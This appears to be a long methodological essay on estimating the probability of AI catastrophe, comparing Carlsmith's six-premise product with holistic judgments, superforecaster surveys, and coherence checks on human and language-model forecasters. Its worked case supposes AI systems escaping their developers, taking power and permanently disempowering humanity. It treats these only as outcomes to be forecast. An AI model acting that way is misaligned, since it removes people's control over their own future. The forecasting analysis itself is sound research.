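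If an estimator gives five near-certain stages 95% each because she doesn't like to go higher, together they reduce her final estimate by 23%. She should merge them into one stage and ask how likely it is that at least one of the five fails. If her answer is 3%, the separate 95% figures mostly reflected her habit of avoiding higher numbers, and the merged stage should get 97%.

Three versions are usually enough: a short one with two or three stages, the one the forecaster would naturally write, and a long one with about twice as many stages. With only two versions, she can see that the totals differ, but not whether they keep falling as the chain gets longer. A fourth or fifth version adds little, because by then she remembers her earlier answers and adjusts the new ones to match. If other people can help, she should give each person one version.

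Before starting, an estimator should write down the outcome in one sentence and check that every version ends with exactly that outcome and allows the same scenarios. Carlsmith's shorter version, for example, drops the requirement of strong incentives, so to get equal totals she would have to put it back into the second premise. With his original probabilities, that premise would then get 32% and the last one 24.7%.

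She should also decide on the versions before she calculates any totals, so she can't keep dividing until she gets the answer she wants. When she splits a list of routes, she should split all the main branches in about the same detail, so one danger doesn't look larger just because she can name more forms of it.

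## Comparing the product with a direct judgment of the whole

An estimator who keeps merging stages eventually has to judge the probability of the outcome directly. This judgment is called the holistic estimate, or sometimes a gut estimate, although she may have thought about it for weeks. If her stages multiply to 5% but her holistic estimate of the same outcome is 20%, her beliefs are inconsistent and she needs to find out why.

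### What a direct judgment can include

Some reasons for doubt don't belong to any particular stage. Carlsmith says his picture of an AI catastrophe feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future of this kind are usually wrong, often in ways nobody considered. This is a rough base rate, a judgment of how often such predictions come true, and it applies no more to premise 2 than to premise 5. An estimator who judges the whole directly can take it into account, along with routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out and the opinions of people who have reached very different totals.

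Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, gave the six premises probabilities of 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. These multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and also argued for deferring at least a little to pessimists. If both of his numbers are right, about a third of the risk lies outside the six premises (1 − 44/65). He could test this by trying to describe the scenarios that make up that third. If he couldn't, some of his stage probabilities were probably too low.

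An estimator should check whether her stage probabilities already reflect the general doubts she is about to add. Carlsmith says he tried to work his "outside view" considerations into the probabilities of his premises, though only hazily. A reader who halves his 5% because specific predictions usually fail is therefore counting some of that doubt twice.

### Writing it down before scoring the stages

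People who have just seen a number tend to give estimates close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. An estimator who has calculated 5% from her stage estimates will find it very hard to say what she would otherwise have thought, so she should write down her direct judgment before doing the calculation.

Carlsmith already had his six premises in mind when he wrote the shorter and reworded versions that he used as cross-checks. The agreement between his totals is therefore weak evidence of what total he would have given before he had thought of any premises.

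Good Judgment, a forecasting company, met the same difficulty when it asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to review Carlsmith's report. The survey explained the worry about multiplied stages and included a question about whether each forecaster's product differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The question was sensible, but it came after the forecasters had scored the stages, so they had to guess what they would have said before arriving at a product.

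Writing the direct judgment first can also introduce bias, because she may then choose stage probabilities whose product is close to it. But it is harder to adjust six probabilities to reach a target without calculating their product than to adjust a single number. If she leaves the multiplication until the end, her first estimate will therefore bias her second less than it would in the reverse order.

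### Agreeing on the question

A direct judgment also goes wrong if the question is vague. The definitions in Carlsmith's premises require an estimator to decide what counts as misaligned power-seeking or disempowerment. Someone who is asked for "the risk from AI" has to choose the outcome and the date herself.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how much a forecast can depend on how the outcome is defined. The collaboration brought together people concerned about AI catastrophe and people sceptical of it. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much towards the other. But for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including major falls in population, very low well-being and extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. A sceptic asked loosely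 about "AI disaster" could answer 30% or far less, depending on which outcome she had in mind.

The same applies to the questions about technology that go into such estimates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and experts about several threats to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound economic transformation. They gave only a 3.8% chance to "transformative AI" by the same year, defined as global output exceeding its previous annual record by more than 15%. The first probability is more than three times the second, although both terms are used for AI that drastically changes the world.

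Other people's reactions may also distort the answer. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought he had seen a pattern among people worried about AI. Someone starts out believing that the chance of doom is 25% or 70%, fears looking like a crackpot, and finds a way to justify something between 1% and 10%. The XPT's question documentation included a 10% estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord and a similar one by Carlsmith. One participant, whose own estimate of AI extinction was 22%, suspected that many forecasters treated these as the extreme position and didn't want to go beyond it. These are only suspicions, and social pressure can also raise estimates. Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most about AI are friends and colleagues heavily selected for being concerned about it.

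Social pressure probably affects the total more than the stages, because the total is the number people quote. That gives an estimator a reason to record her direct judgment privately. A workable procedure is:

- Write the outcome in one sentence, with a date and a note of what it excludes. If the aim is to test a particular chain, the sentence should cover only catastrophes that satisfy all of its stages. A second estimate can cover every route.
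- Write down a few comparison cases and how good the comparisons are, before settling on a number.
- Compare the outcome with a chance event. A 5% probability is the same as rolling a 1 on a twenty-sided die. She should ask which is more likely, not which she would rather bet on, since winnings are worth little after an existential catastrophe.
- State the number the other way round, as confidence that the outcome won't happen, and see whether she still accepts it.
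- Give a range as well as a best guess, date the page and put it away until she has scored the stages.

She can also estimate the probability of a wider outcome that includes the first. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger reports that superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any source, while domain experts gave 6%. Someone who accepts the 1% can't consistently give 3% to extinction caused by AI in the same period, though she can give 3% to existential catastrophe from AI, which also includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

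### The superforecasters' 1%

The Good Judgment project provides the best-documented case of a product that doesn't match the stated total. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the project. Forecasters first worked alone in September 2022. Later they could question one another on a shared platform, other superforecasters added their views, and everyone could revise their answers one last time in May 2023. The table gives the median final answer for each of Carlsmith's premises.

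| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

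The superforecasters' stated probability that all six premises hold was 1%, about five times the product.

The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most on premises 4 and 5. Given the first three premises, they put the chance that both are true at about 1%, while he put it at 26%. They were more confident than he was in the first three, giving them a 42% chance of all being true, against his 21%. They also gave only a 40% chance to the last premise, which Carlsmith considers largely a matter of ethics. A good record of predicting elections and wars doesn't tell us much about someone's judgment of what would make the future worth having.

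The first five stages in the superforecasters' column multiply to 0.5%, so even a probability of 100% for the last one couldn't bring the total to 1%. These answers would contradict one another if one person had given them all, but each figure is a median, the middle answer when the forecasters' answers are put in order, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

Suppose three forecasters judge two stages. Ann gives 20% and 80%, Ben gives 80% and 20%, and Cara gives 20% to both. Their products are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median product is 16%. But the median for each stage is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The two results differ even though no forecaster has made a mistake. If Cara gives 50% to both stages instead, the median product is still 16%, but the product of the medians rises to 25% and is now the larger of the two.

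This reversal occurred in the first round of the Good Judgment project. The medians for the six premises were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.9%, while the median overall estimate was 0.3%. The product was therefore three times the overall estimate in the first round and a fifth of it in the last. A bias that always lowers products can't easily explain this change.

### What the individual answers add

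The individual answers from the first round allow a fairer test, because each person's product can be compared with the same person's total. Of 21 superforecasters, 17 gave a percentage for every premise and a single overall number. (This leaves out one person whose two sets of answers Carlsmith averaged.) For 13 of the 17, the overall number matches the product of the six premises, apart from rounding and very small differences. These 13 presumably multiplied, so their totals are not holistic estimates, and the match doesn't show whether they would have given the same number if they had estimated it directly.

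The other four are more interesting.

| Superforecaster | Answers for premises 4, 5 and 6 | Product of all six | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI expert 4 | 7%, 5%, 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 40%, 15%, 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 50%, 20%, 98% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 100%, 20%, 99% | 16% | 12% |

Three of the totals are higher than the products and one is lower. Unlisted routes can't explain the lower total, because adding routes can only raise it. Perhaps this forecaster distrusted their stage probabilities, or looked at 16% and thought it was too high.

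Unlisted routes don't seem to explain the first row either, since they would have to account for almost the entire 5%. A simpler explanation is that expert 4 gave marginal probabilities for the last three premises. The answers would then mean a 7% chance of very costly damage by 2070, a 5% chance of disempowerment and a 6% chance of catastrophe, which roughly fits a total of 5%. If they were conditional probabilities, the last one would mean that AI permanently disempowering nearly everybody had only a 6% chance of being an existential catastrophe. Some people might believe that, but then the total should have been tiny. Expert 9's answers follow a similar pattern.

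This is a guess about two people, but it affects how to read the medians. The questions on the form were explicitly about conditional probabilities. If a few forecasters answered a different question, the medians for the last premises combine two kinds of answer, and multiplying them may make the risk look too low. The direct total was useful here because a forecaster could have noticed at once that a product 700 times smaller than their stated total was a mistake.

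### Totals for other dates and other definitions

Good Judgment also asked how likely humanity was to go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 through loss of control of AGI, assuming AGI existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 6%. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, which again differs from 1%.

This difference needs even less explaining. The 2.4% covers catastrophes over another 130 years, and they don't have to satisfy Carlsmith's six premises. But it leaves out worlds where AGI arrives after 2070 and worlds where a less general system causes the disaster. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, so a forecaster could give 80% to such systems by 2070 and 40% to AGI. Carlsmith wondered, though, whether the definitions justified such a large gap.

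A forecaster could check her own answers by asking where the additional risk comes from. The 1% and 2.4% figures can't both be right if she thinks nearly all of that risk comes before 2070 and passes through the six premises, but they can if she thinks AI systems could stay under control for decades and then escape it.

The 2.4% also depends on who estimates the first factor. It falls to 0.8% if we replace the 40% with the XPT superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070. Views have also changed since then. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters' most common forecast when its survey began was that AI would be the technology of the decade. By the eighth wave, their most common forecast was that AI would be the technology of the century. An estimator who judged the total in 2023 and updated only her stages in 2026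 would be comparing estimates based on different evidence.

### Bensinger's objection to the 5%

Bensinger also applied a holistic check to Carlsmith's estimate after Carlsmith published his draft in 2021. He pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed to him like a lot of confidence. It looked to him as if such a catastrophe would happen unless something surprising prevented it. He argued that if one really was on the way, somebody who studied the question carefully shouldn't end up about 94% sure that it wasn't. He thought such a result would require a mistake in method, and his first guess was the multiple-stage fallacy. He also asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate if the present evidence didn't.

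Bensinger acknowledged the obvious answer that it can be ordinary to be highly confident a claim is false when the claim is specific enough. If an urn holds balls of seventeen colours, for example, a person can think about it for years and still be about 94% sure that the next ball won't be magenta. So the objection depends on whether AI catastrophe is more like drawing one colour among many or more like the natural continuation of current trends.

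Carlsmith replied that he took the worry seriously and that 5% might be too low, though it sometimes seemed too high to him. In that reply he gave his range as 0.1% to 40%, but his report later printed the low end as 1%. He didn't think the strangeness of being so sure that humanity won't lose everything to a particular cause was a forceful argument by itself, because one has to look at the case for that cause.

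He said his estimate would rise if the considerations he counted against catastrophe turned out to be weak, for instance if specialised systems couldn't do most of the work or if early failures didn't lead people to correct the problem. It would also rise if a large, established body of experts supported a higher number with models as good as those used for climate change, or if people had a record of correctly predicting such catastrophes decades ahead.

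Carlsmith thought the objection might reflect a deeper challenge about whether his method would detect a catastrophe that was really coming. He doubted that this was a fair standard. If Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, people should give his next one a low probability, even though the world might look exactly as it does now if he is about to be right.

The example is sound, and it shifts the dispute to which probability to start from. Evidence that looks the same whether or not a catastrophe is coming can't move anyone far from their starting probability. Carlsmith started by treating catastrophe as a specific story that needed support, while Bensinger treated it as the default outcome unless something prevented it. Bensinger argued elsewhere in the exchange that 5% is no more cautious than 95%, because each is a confident prediction. Another participant answered that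 the two aren't symmetrical, since most events as specific as "AI outmanoeuvres and permanently disempowers humanity" never happen, and the case for this one depends on an argument with several conditions. That reply is persuasive about specific events in general, but it doesn't settle this case, because Bensinger claimed that one underlying situation makes the conditions jointly likely.

Bensinger's objection is limited as a consistency check because it compares his own direct judgment with Carlsmith's product, and two people can disagree without either being incoherent. It reveals an inconsistency only if Carlsmith, on hearing "95% confident", finds that he isn't that confident. Readers can try the same check on themselves, but someone who is shocked by the 95% may be assuming that the technology will arrive, when 35 of the 95 percentage points are the chance that nobody can build the systems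 by 2070.

### Direct judgments of detailed stories

None of this shows that a direct judgment is more accurate than a product. The best-known evidence against direct judgments is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had protested against nuclear power, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. In some versions about 85% of people chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

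Some critics replied that people had understood the question differently, because "Linda is a bank teller" can sound like "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". When the first option described Linda as a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement, fewer people made the error, but 57% still did. People have also made it when betting real money. Asking how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description reduced the error rate to about 20% in one experiment, although the error has persisted in some studies that asked for counts.

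Another experiment is closer to forecasting. Policy experts gave an average probability of 4% to the Soviet Union invading Poland and the United States breaking off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union in the following year. A separate group gave 1% to the United States breaking off relations for any reason. A break for any reason includes a break after an invasion, so it can't be less likely. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the more specific prediction seem more plausible.

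An account of AI catastrophe that follows Carlsmith's six premises gives a reason for each event. Someone who reads it and then directly judges the probability of the whole may give too high a number because the story is coherent. So if her direct judgment is higher than her product, she can't assume that the product is too low. Naming specific causes can also raise a judged probability, as support theory predicts, so the sentence describing the outcome should not retell the story.

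In a 1973 experiment where the right answers were known, Maya Bar-Hillel found errors in both directions. People chose which of two events to bet on. One was drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. When the other was drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of success was 0.9^7, or 48%. When the other was drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, most preferred the single draw, although the chance of at least one red marble was 52%.

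The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust enough for the number of draws. They will therefore tend to overestimate the probability of a catastrophe that requires many likely steps, and underestimate the probability of one that any of many unlikely failures could cause. Carlsmith's warning that a direct forecast can hide the number of requirements fits the first case, and Soares's view that ruin can come about in many ways fits the second. An estimator who doesn't know which of them is right doesn't know whether to adjust her direct judgment up or down.

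### When splitting a question improves accuracy

Whether the product is more accurate than a direct judgment depends partly on whether the estimator's errors are random or all in the same direction. Suppose each of her six stage probabilities is typically off by 20% of its value, and her direct guess is often wrong by a factor of three. If the stage errors are random, some of them cancel, and the product is typically off by about 50% (20% × √6), which is better than the direct guess. If all six probabilities are 20% too low, nothing cancels, and the product is 74% too low (1 − 0.8^6), or almost a factor of four, which is worse than the direct guess.

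Less error accumulates when the estimator judges the outcome separately under different background conditions and takes a weighted average, instead of multiplying a chain. In the earlier example, catastrophe had a 20% chance with very fast AI progress and 5% without it. If fast progress has a 30% chance and each of her two judgments is randomly off by 4 percentage points, the average is off by only about 3. H. V. Ravinder, Don Kleinmuntz and James Dyer analysed this kind of decomposition mathematically in 1988 and showed that it can make a probability more reliable. The benefit depends on the estimator judging the parts about as well as she would have judged the whole.

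In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong compared direct estimates of a quantity with estimates made by multiplying its parts. They collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Splitting the problem into parts improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but it often made estimates worse for other problems.

This result seems to favour stages, since the risk of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, but the people in these experiments were estimating quantities with a true value that someone could look up, and they often knew something solid about the parts. A person who can't guess how much of a product a country uses may have a fair idea of its population. It is much less clear that anyone knows premise 5 better than the whole. Quantities also have no upper limit, so an overestimate of one part can make up for an underestimate of another.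 The probabilities of Carlsmith's premises can't exceed 100%, and when the correct value is close to that limit, there is little room to overestimate it.

Forecasting tournaments offer evidence closer to the task. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, draws on a tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, and an interview with a superforecaster. Successful forecasters recommend breaking questions into parts, among other habits. One forecaster who joined the discussion of Carlsmith's draft said this helps because people tend to overestimate the chance of an event when they see suggestive early signs, such as a clash that might lead to war, and working through the remaining steps lowers their estimate. The longest path this forecaster remembered using had four steps. Good forecasters have many other good habits,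 however, so their success doesn't show how much splitting questions helps.

Tournament questions also resolve within months or a few years, so a forecaster who splits them into steps badly learns of the mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that forecasters chosen for their skill with near-term current events may not be as good at predicting radically new events far in the future. An estimator can at least check which way she errs on questions that resolve soon. She might take thirty events that each require several steps and will resolve within the year, write down a direct probability for each event, estimate the probabilities of the steps a week later, and compare both the direct estimates and the products with what happens. If her products are regularly too low, she has reason to distrust her product for 2070, though less reason than she would have for next year's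 questions.

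## What to do when the results disagree

Suppose an estimator has run the checks and now has three numbers for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Her chain of stages multiplies to 5%, her list of routes adds up to 12%, and her holistic estimate is 20%. She could average them, but the average would still contain whatever mistakes produced the three numbers. Before combining anything, she should ask five questions, in this order:

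1. Do all the versions describe the same event by the same date?
2. Does the chain leave out routes that the other versions include?
3. Did she score any stage without fully assuming the earlier ones?
4. Does the result move when she changes the number of stages or routes?
5. Does the holistic figure rest on evidence or on mood?

To save work, the forecaster should first check whether the versions describe the same outcome, because if they don't, the numbers may not conflict. She should then correct the conditional probabilities before changing the number of stages. The product of marginal probabilities can shrink as she adds stages even if she is willing to give high numbers, so she couldn't tell whether a drop came from using marginal probabilities or from her reluctance to give high numbers. She should turn to the holistic estimate last, when she knows which considerations the stages already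 cover.

### A worked case

She starts by writing down the outcome: by 2070, AI systems beyond human control have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.

Her chain has four stages: developers can build capable enough systems (70%), they deploy misaligned ones (40%), those systems do enormous damage (45%), and the damage grows until nearly everyone is disempowered (40%). Her list has four routes, which she took in order so that they don't overlap: deployed systems take power (6%), a system escapes from its developer before deployment (2%), institutions gradually hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back (1%), or a small group of people uses AI to seize power (3%).

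**Event and date.** A group that seizes power with obedient AI systems hasn't lost control of them, so that route doesn't fit the written outcome. Removing it lowers the list's total to 9%. Her holistic estimate of 20% covered AI disasters of every kind, at any time this century. When she estimates only the written outcome, she gets 14%. She has now seen her other totals, so the 14% is less independent than the 20%, and she keeps a record of both.

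**Missing routes.** The chain covers only systems that somebody deploys, so it leaves out the early escape and the gradual handover. Together these add 3 percentage points, which brings the chain's total to 8%. She doesn't change any stage, because nothing so far suggests that a stage is wrong.

**Conditional probabilities.** She gave the last stage only 40% because she expected regulators to step in quickly. But that probability is conditional on regulators having already let misaligned systems onto the market and failed to prevent enormous damage. She therefore raises her estimate to 55%, and the four stages now multiply to 7%. She had based the 6% in her list on the same expectation about regulators, so she reconsiders it too and settles on 8%. The totals are now 10% for the chain with its additions and 11% for the list.

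**Number of stages and routes.** She rewrites the chain with eight stages and gets 5.1%. She gave 90% to each of four steps she considers nearly certain, which implies a 34% chance that at least one fails. When asked about the four together, she puts that chance at 10%. This raises the eight-stage estimate to 7.0%, so she leaves the original chain unchanged. The list has a similar problem, except that splitting a route raises the estimate. Her 2% for an early escape was the sum of four entries (theft, a disloyal employee, a botched test and a software flaw) at 0.5% each, the smallest number she likes to write. When she treats them as a single route, she gives it 1%, which lowers both totals by one percentage point.

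She writes down what led her to 14%, to separate evidence from mood. The higher numbers given by several people who have studied the subject for years are evidence, but the vivid story about an AI takeover that she read that morning is not. On two later days, she estimates again without looking at her earlier answers and gets 10% and 12%. She uses the median of the three estimates, 12%.

| After checking | Chain, with additions | Routes | Holistic |
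| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Event and date | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| Missing routes | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Conditional probabilities | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| Number of stages and routes | 9% | 10% | 14% |
| Evidence or mood | 9% | 10% | 12% |

She stops there because the remaining gap of three points is smaller than the four-point difference between her own holistic answers on different days. The gap may also have a real cause. If the experts' opinions are a reason to expect more risk, they should raise some of her stage probabilities, but she can't say which ones.

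### Finding where a disagreement lies

In that case, the estimate for one stage was clearly too low. Sometimes small differences at every stage produce a large difference in the total, so no single stage explains the disagreement.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 65% means odds of 65/35, or about 1.86. Raising those odds by 40% gives 2.6, which is a probability of 2.6/3.6, or 72%. The table shows the same increase in odds for all six of Carlsmith's premises, alongside the probabilities Eli Lifland gave in his review.

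| Premise | Original | With odds 40% higher | Lifland | Lifland divided by original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 72% | 65% | 1.00 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% | 1.13 |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 48% | 75% | 1.88 |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 72% | 90% | 1.38 |
| 5. Disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 48% | 80% | 2.00 |
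| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 96% | 95% | 1.00 |
| Product | 5.1% | 9.9% | 30% | 5.84 |

No premise rises by more than about eight percentage points, yet the total nearly doubles, from 5.1% to 9.9%. (The rounded figures in the table multiply to 9.7%.) Dividing the odds by 1.4 instead lowers the total to 2.3%. Two people could therefore differ by a factor of four on the total without disagreeing strongly about any premise. They would waste their time looking for one decisive premise, and might do better to ask whether one of them is slightly more pessimistic about every premise.

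Modest disagreements about each premise can't explain every gap between estimates. If Carlsmith had tripled the odds of every premise, he would have got about Lifland's 30%. To reach Soares's 77%, he would have had to multiply the odds of each one by about 16, which would raise a premise from 40% to 91%. People that far apart must disagree strongly about at least some premises.

The last column shows which premises contribute most to the gap between the two totals. The six ratios multiply to 5.84, the ratio between the totals, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 5.84. Dividing each logarithm by that sum gives the premise's share of the gap. Premise 5 accounts for 39%, premise 3 for 36%, premise 4 for 18% and premise 2 for 7%. Lifland and Carlsmith should therefore spend most of any discussion on how hard alignment is (premise 3) and whether people could contain a disaster that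 had already begun (premise 5). An estimator can compare two of her own chains in the same way if they have the same stages.

### Combining estimates that still differ

If the estimates still disagree after the diagnosis, or if they come from different people, several formal methods can combine them into a single set of numbers.

The simplest response is to average the results. The mean of the original 5%, 12% and 20% is 12.3%. The estimator could instead average the log-odds. The three probabilities have odds of 0.053, 0.136 and 0.25, whose natural logarithms are −2.94, −1.99 and −1.39. The average of these is −2.11, which converts back to odds of 0.122 and a probability of 10.8%.

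The two averages can be much further apart. If the chain had given 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would have been 10.7% and the log-odds average 3.1%. Averaging log-odds gives a lot of influence to very small probabilities, and a long chain with badly scored stages can easily produce one. An estimator who suspects her chain is too low for that reason should be wary of averaging log-odds.

The choice also depends on what the numbers represent. If she thinks one of three models of the world is right, and each is equally likely, the rules of probability require the plain mean. If the numbers are three imperfect estimates from the same evidence, averaging log-odds may be more sensible. After the diagnosis, the choice hardly matters, because both methods give an average of about 10.3% for 9%, 10% and 12%.

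Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown worked out the idea of imperfect readings in 1979. They treated each stated probability as a noisy measurement of an underlying coherent opinion, much as a surveyor treats several readings of the same angle. More reliable measurements get more weight. Suppose the estimator expects her holistic estimate to be off by twice as much, in log-odds, as her chain or her list. Weights depend on the square of the typical error, so the holistic estimate gets a quarter of the weight of each of the others. The weighted average of the original numbers is then:

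(−2.94 − 1.99 − 0.25 × 1.39) / 2.25 = −2.35

This converts to 8.7%, compared with 10.8% when all three count equally.

Averaging the three estimates requires a judgment about how their errors are related, which is harder than it looks when one person made all three. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging the estimates reduces the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7%. An estimator who is too optimistic about governments in one version will probably make the same mistake in the others.

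A third approach looks for the coherent set of probabilities nearest to the stated ones. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a version proposed by Osherson and Vardi, which minimizes the sum of the squared changes. The result is also the most likely coherent set if every stated probability contains random noise of the same size, so this version is a special case of the measurement approach. Researchers developed the method for panels of experts, but Hess and Levine (2024) suggest in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* that an individual who learns her beliefs are incoherent might want to move to the closest coherent ones.

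In the worked case, the estimator at one point gave 5% for the chain's own route, 3% for other routes and 14% for the total. The two parts should add up to the total, but they fall 6 points short. The adjustment with the smallest sum of squared changes splits this gap equally, raising each part by 2 points and lowering the total by 2, which gives 7%, 5% and 12%.

Her own diagnosis ended with 7%, 2% and 12%. The formal method happened to give the same 7% and 12%, but it raised the probability of the other routes from 3% to 5%, while she lowered it to 2% after noticing that she had inflated one of them by splitting it up. The formal method can't use that information because its only inputs are the three numbers.

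Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example of the same weakness. A forecaster puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance that she wins by at least 5% at 50%. The larger win includes the smaller one, so it can't be more likely. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. But if the correct probabilities are 40% and 30%, the method has changed a correct 40% to 45%.

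Even then, the pair as a whole has improved, because its total squared error has fallen from 0.04 (0.2²) to 0.025 (0.05² + 0.15²). When the rules concern plain probabilities, moving to the nearest coherent set by this measure can't increase the total squared error, though individual estimates in the set may get worse. This guarantee doesn't carry over to conditional probabilities that have to multiply to a total, since a rule about products has a different geometry from a rule about sums.

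When several people give estimates, the order in which they are corrected and combined can change the result. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) considers three procedures: make each person's answers coherent and then combine them, combine them and then make the result coherent, or do both together. Suppose one forecaster gives the 40% and 50% above and another gives 60% and 30%. Correcting the first forecaster's answers and then averaging gives 52.5% and 37.5%. Averaging first gives 50% and 40%, which is already coherent, so averaging hides the first forecaster's mistake.

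### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

This effort is more useful if coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the forecaster who gave the same rain forecast every morning showed, but researchers have tested whether the two usually go together.

Much of the evidence about people comes from methods for combining a group's answers. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* says plain averaging is justifiably popular, but requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. One alternative is to give more weight to people whose probabilities are consistent with each other. If Ann says 10% and Ben says 40%, the plain average is 25%. If Ann gets three times Ben's weight because her answers to related questions are more coherent, the weighted average is 17.5%.

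Giving more weight to people whose probabilities are more coherent has improved group forecasts of sports results and economic figures, and researchers have extended the method to American presidential elections and general-knowledge questions. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* summarises earlier work as showing that it helps both to make people's probabilities coherent and to weight people by how coherent they were to begin with. Coherence weighting is attractive for AI risk because it doesn't require a record of past successes.

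A consistency check wouldn't settle the main disagreements about AI risk. Carlsmith, Lifland and Soares each gave coherent stage probabilities, but their products were 5%, 30% and 77%. We can use the check to identify careless forecasters, but not to choose between careful ones who start from different views of the world.

Researchers can run larger tests on language models, because they can ask a model thousands of related questions separately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) ran ten kinds of check on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then compared the results with the models' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

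One of the ten checks is almost the same as comparing a staged estimate with a direct judgment. It multiplies the probability of one event, the probability of a second given the first, and the probability of a third given both, then compares the product with the model's direct estimate of the probability that all three happen. Models that did badly on this check also tended to forecast badly, with a correlation of 0.78 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.75 on questions generated from news articles. For the version with two events, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71.

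Simpler checks were less informative. One tested whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. Results on this check had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Checks on conditional probabilities may work better because they are harder to pass by habit. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the test with opposites.

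They also warn that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent. Forcing a model's answers to be consistent on particular checks did not reliably make them more accurate, or more consistent on other checks.

Recent studies with newer models support both findings. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next-day return. They measured incoherence as the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers. One set of answers gave 40% to a small fall, 38% to a small rise and 82% to one or the other. The parts add up to only 78%, so a gambler could profit by betting on each part and against the whole. The models' coherence and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91. This may partly reflect luck, because the accuracy scores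 were close together, or prior knowledge, because some models were trained on data from after the dates they were forecasting. The study also covers only stock returns.

The answers of the one model they tested became much less coherent when they added a note from the user saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%" to every question. A stated gut figure can apparently make separate answers inconsistent with each other, which is another reason to put the holistic estimate away before scoring the stages. The incoherence almost vanished when they asked that model all 14 questions at once. People may behave similarly, in which case scoring every version in one sitting will make an estimator's numbers more consistent but weaken the test.

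Making a forecaster more accurate may improve its coherence more readily than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts made it more consistent on the checks from Paleka and colleagues, although the training did not target consistency.

Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of reconciling inconsistent forecasts from GPT-5.1, using 1,587 questions whose answers later became known. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A smaller model trained to revise related forecasts together after reading the reasons behind each one improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasons. Another language model, asked to reconcile the forecasts without special training, made them perfectly coherent but about 4% less accurate.

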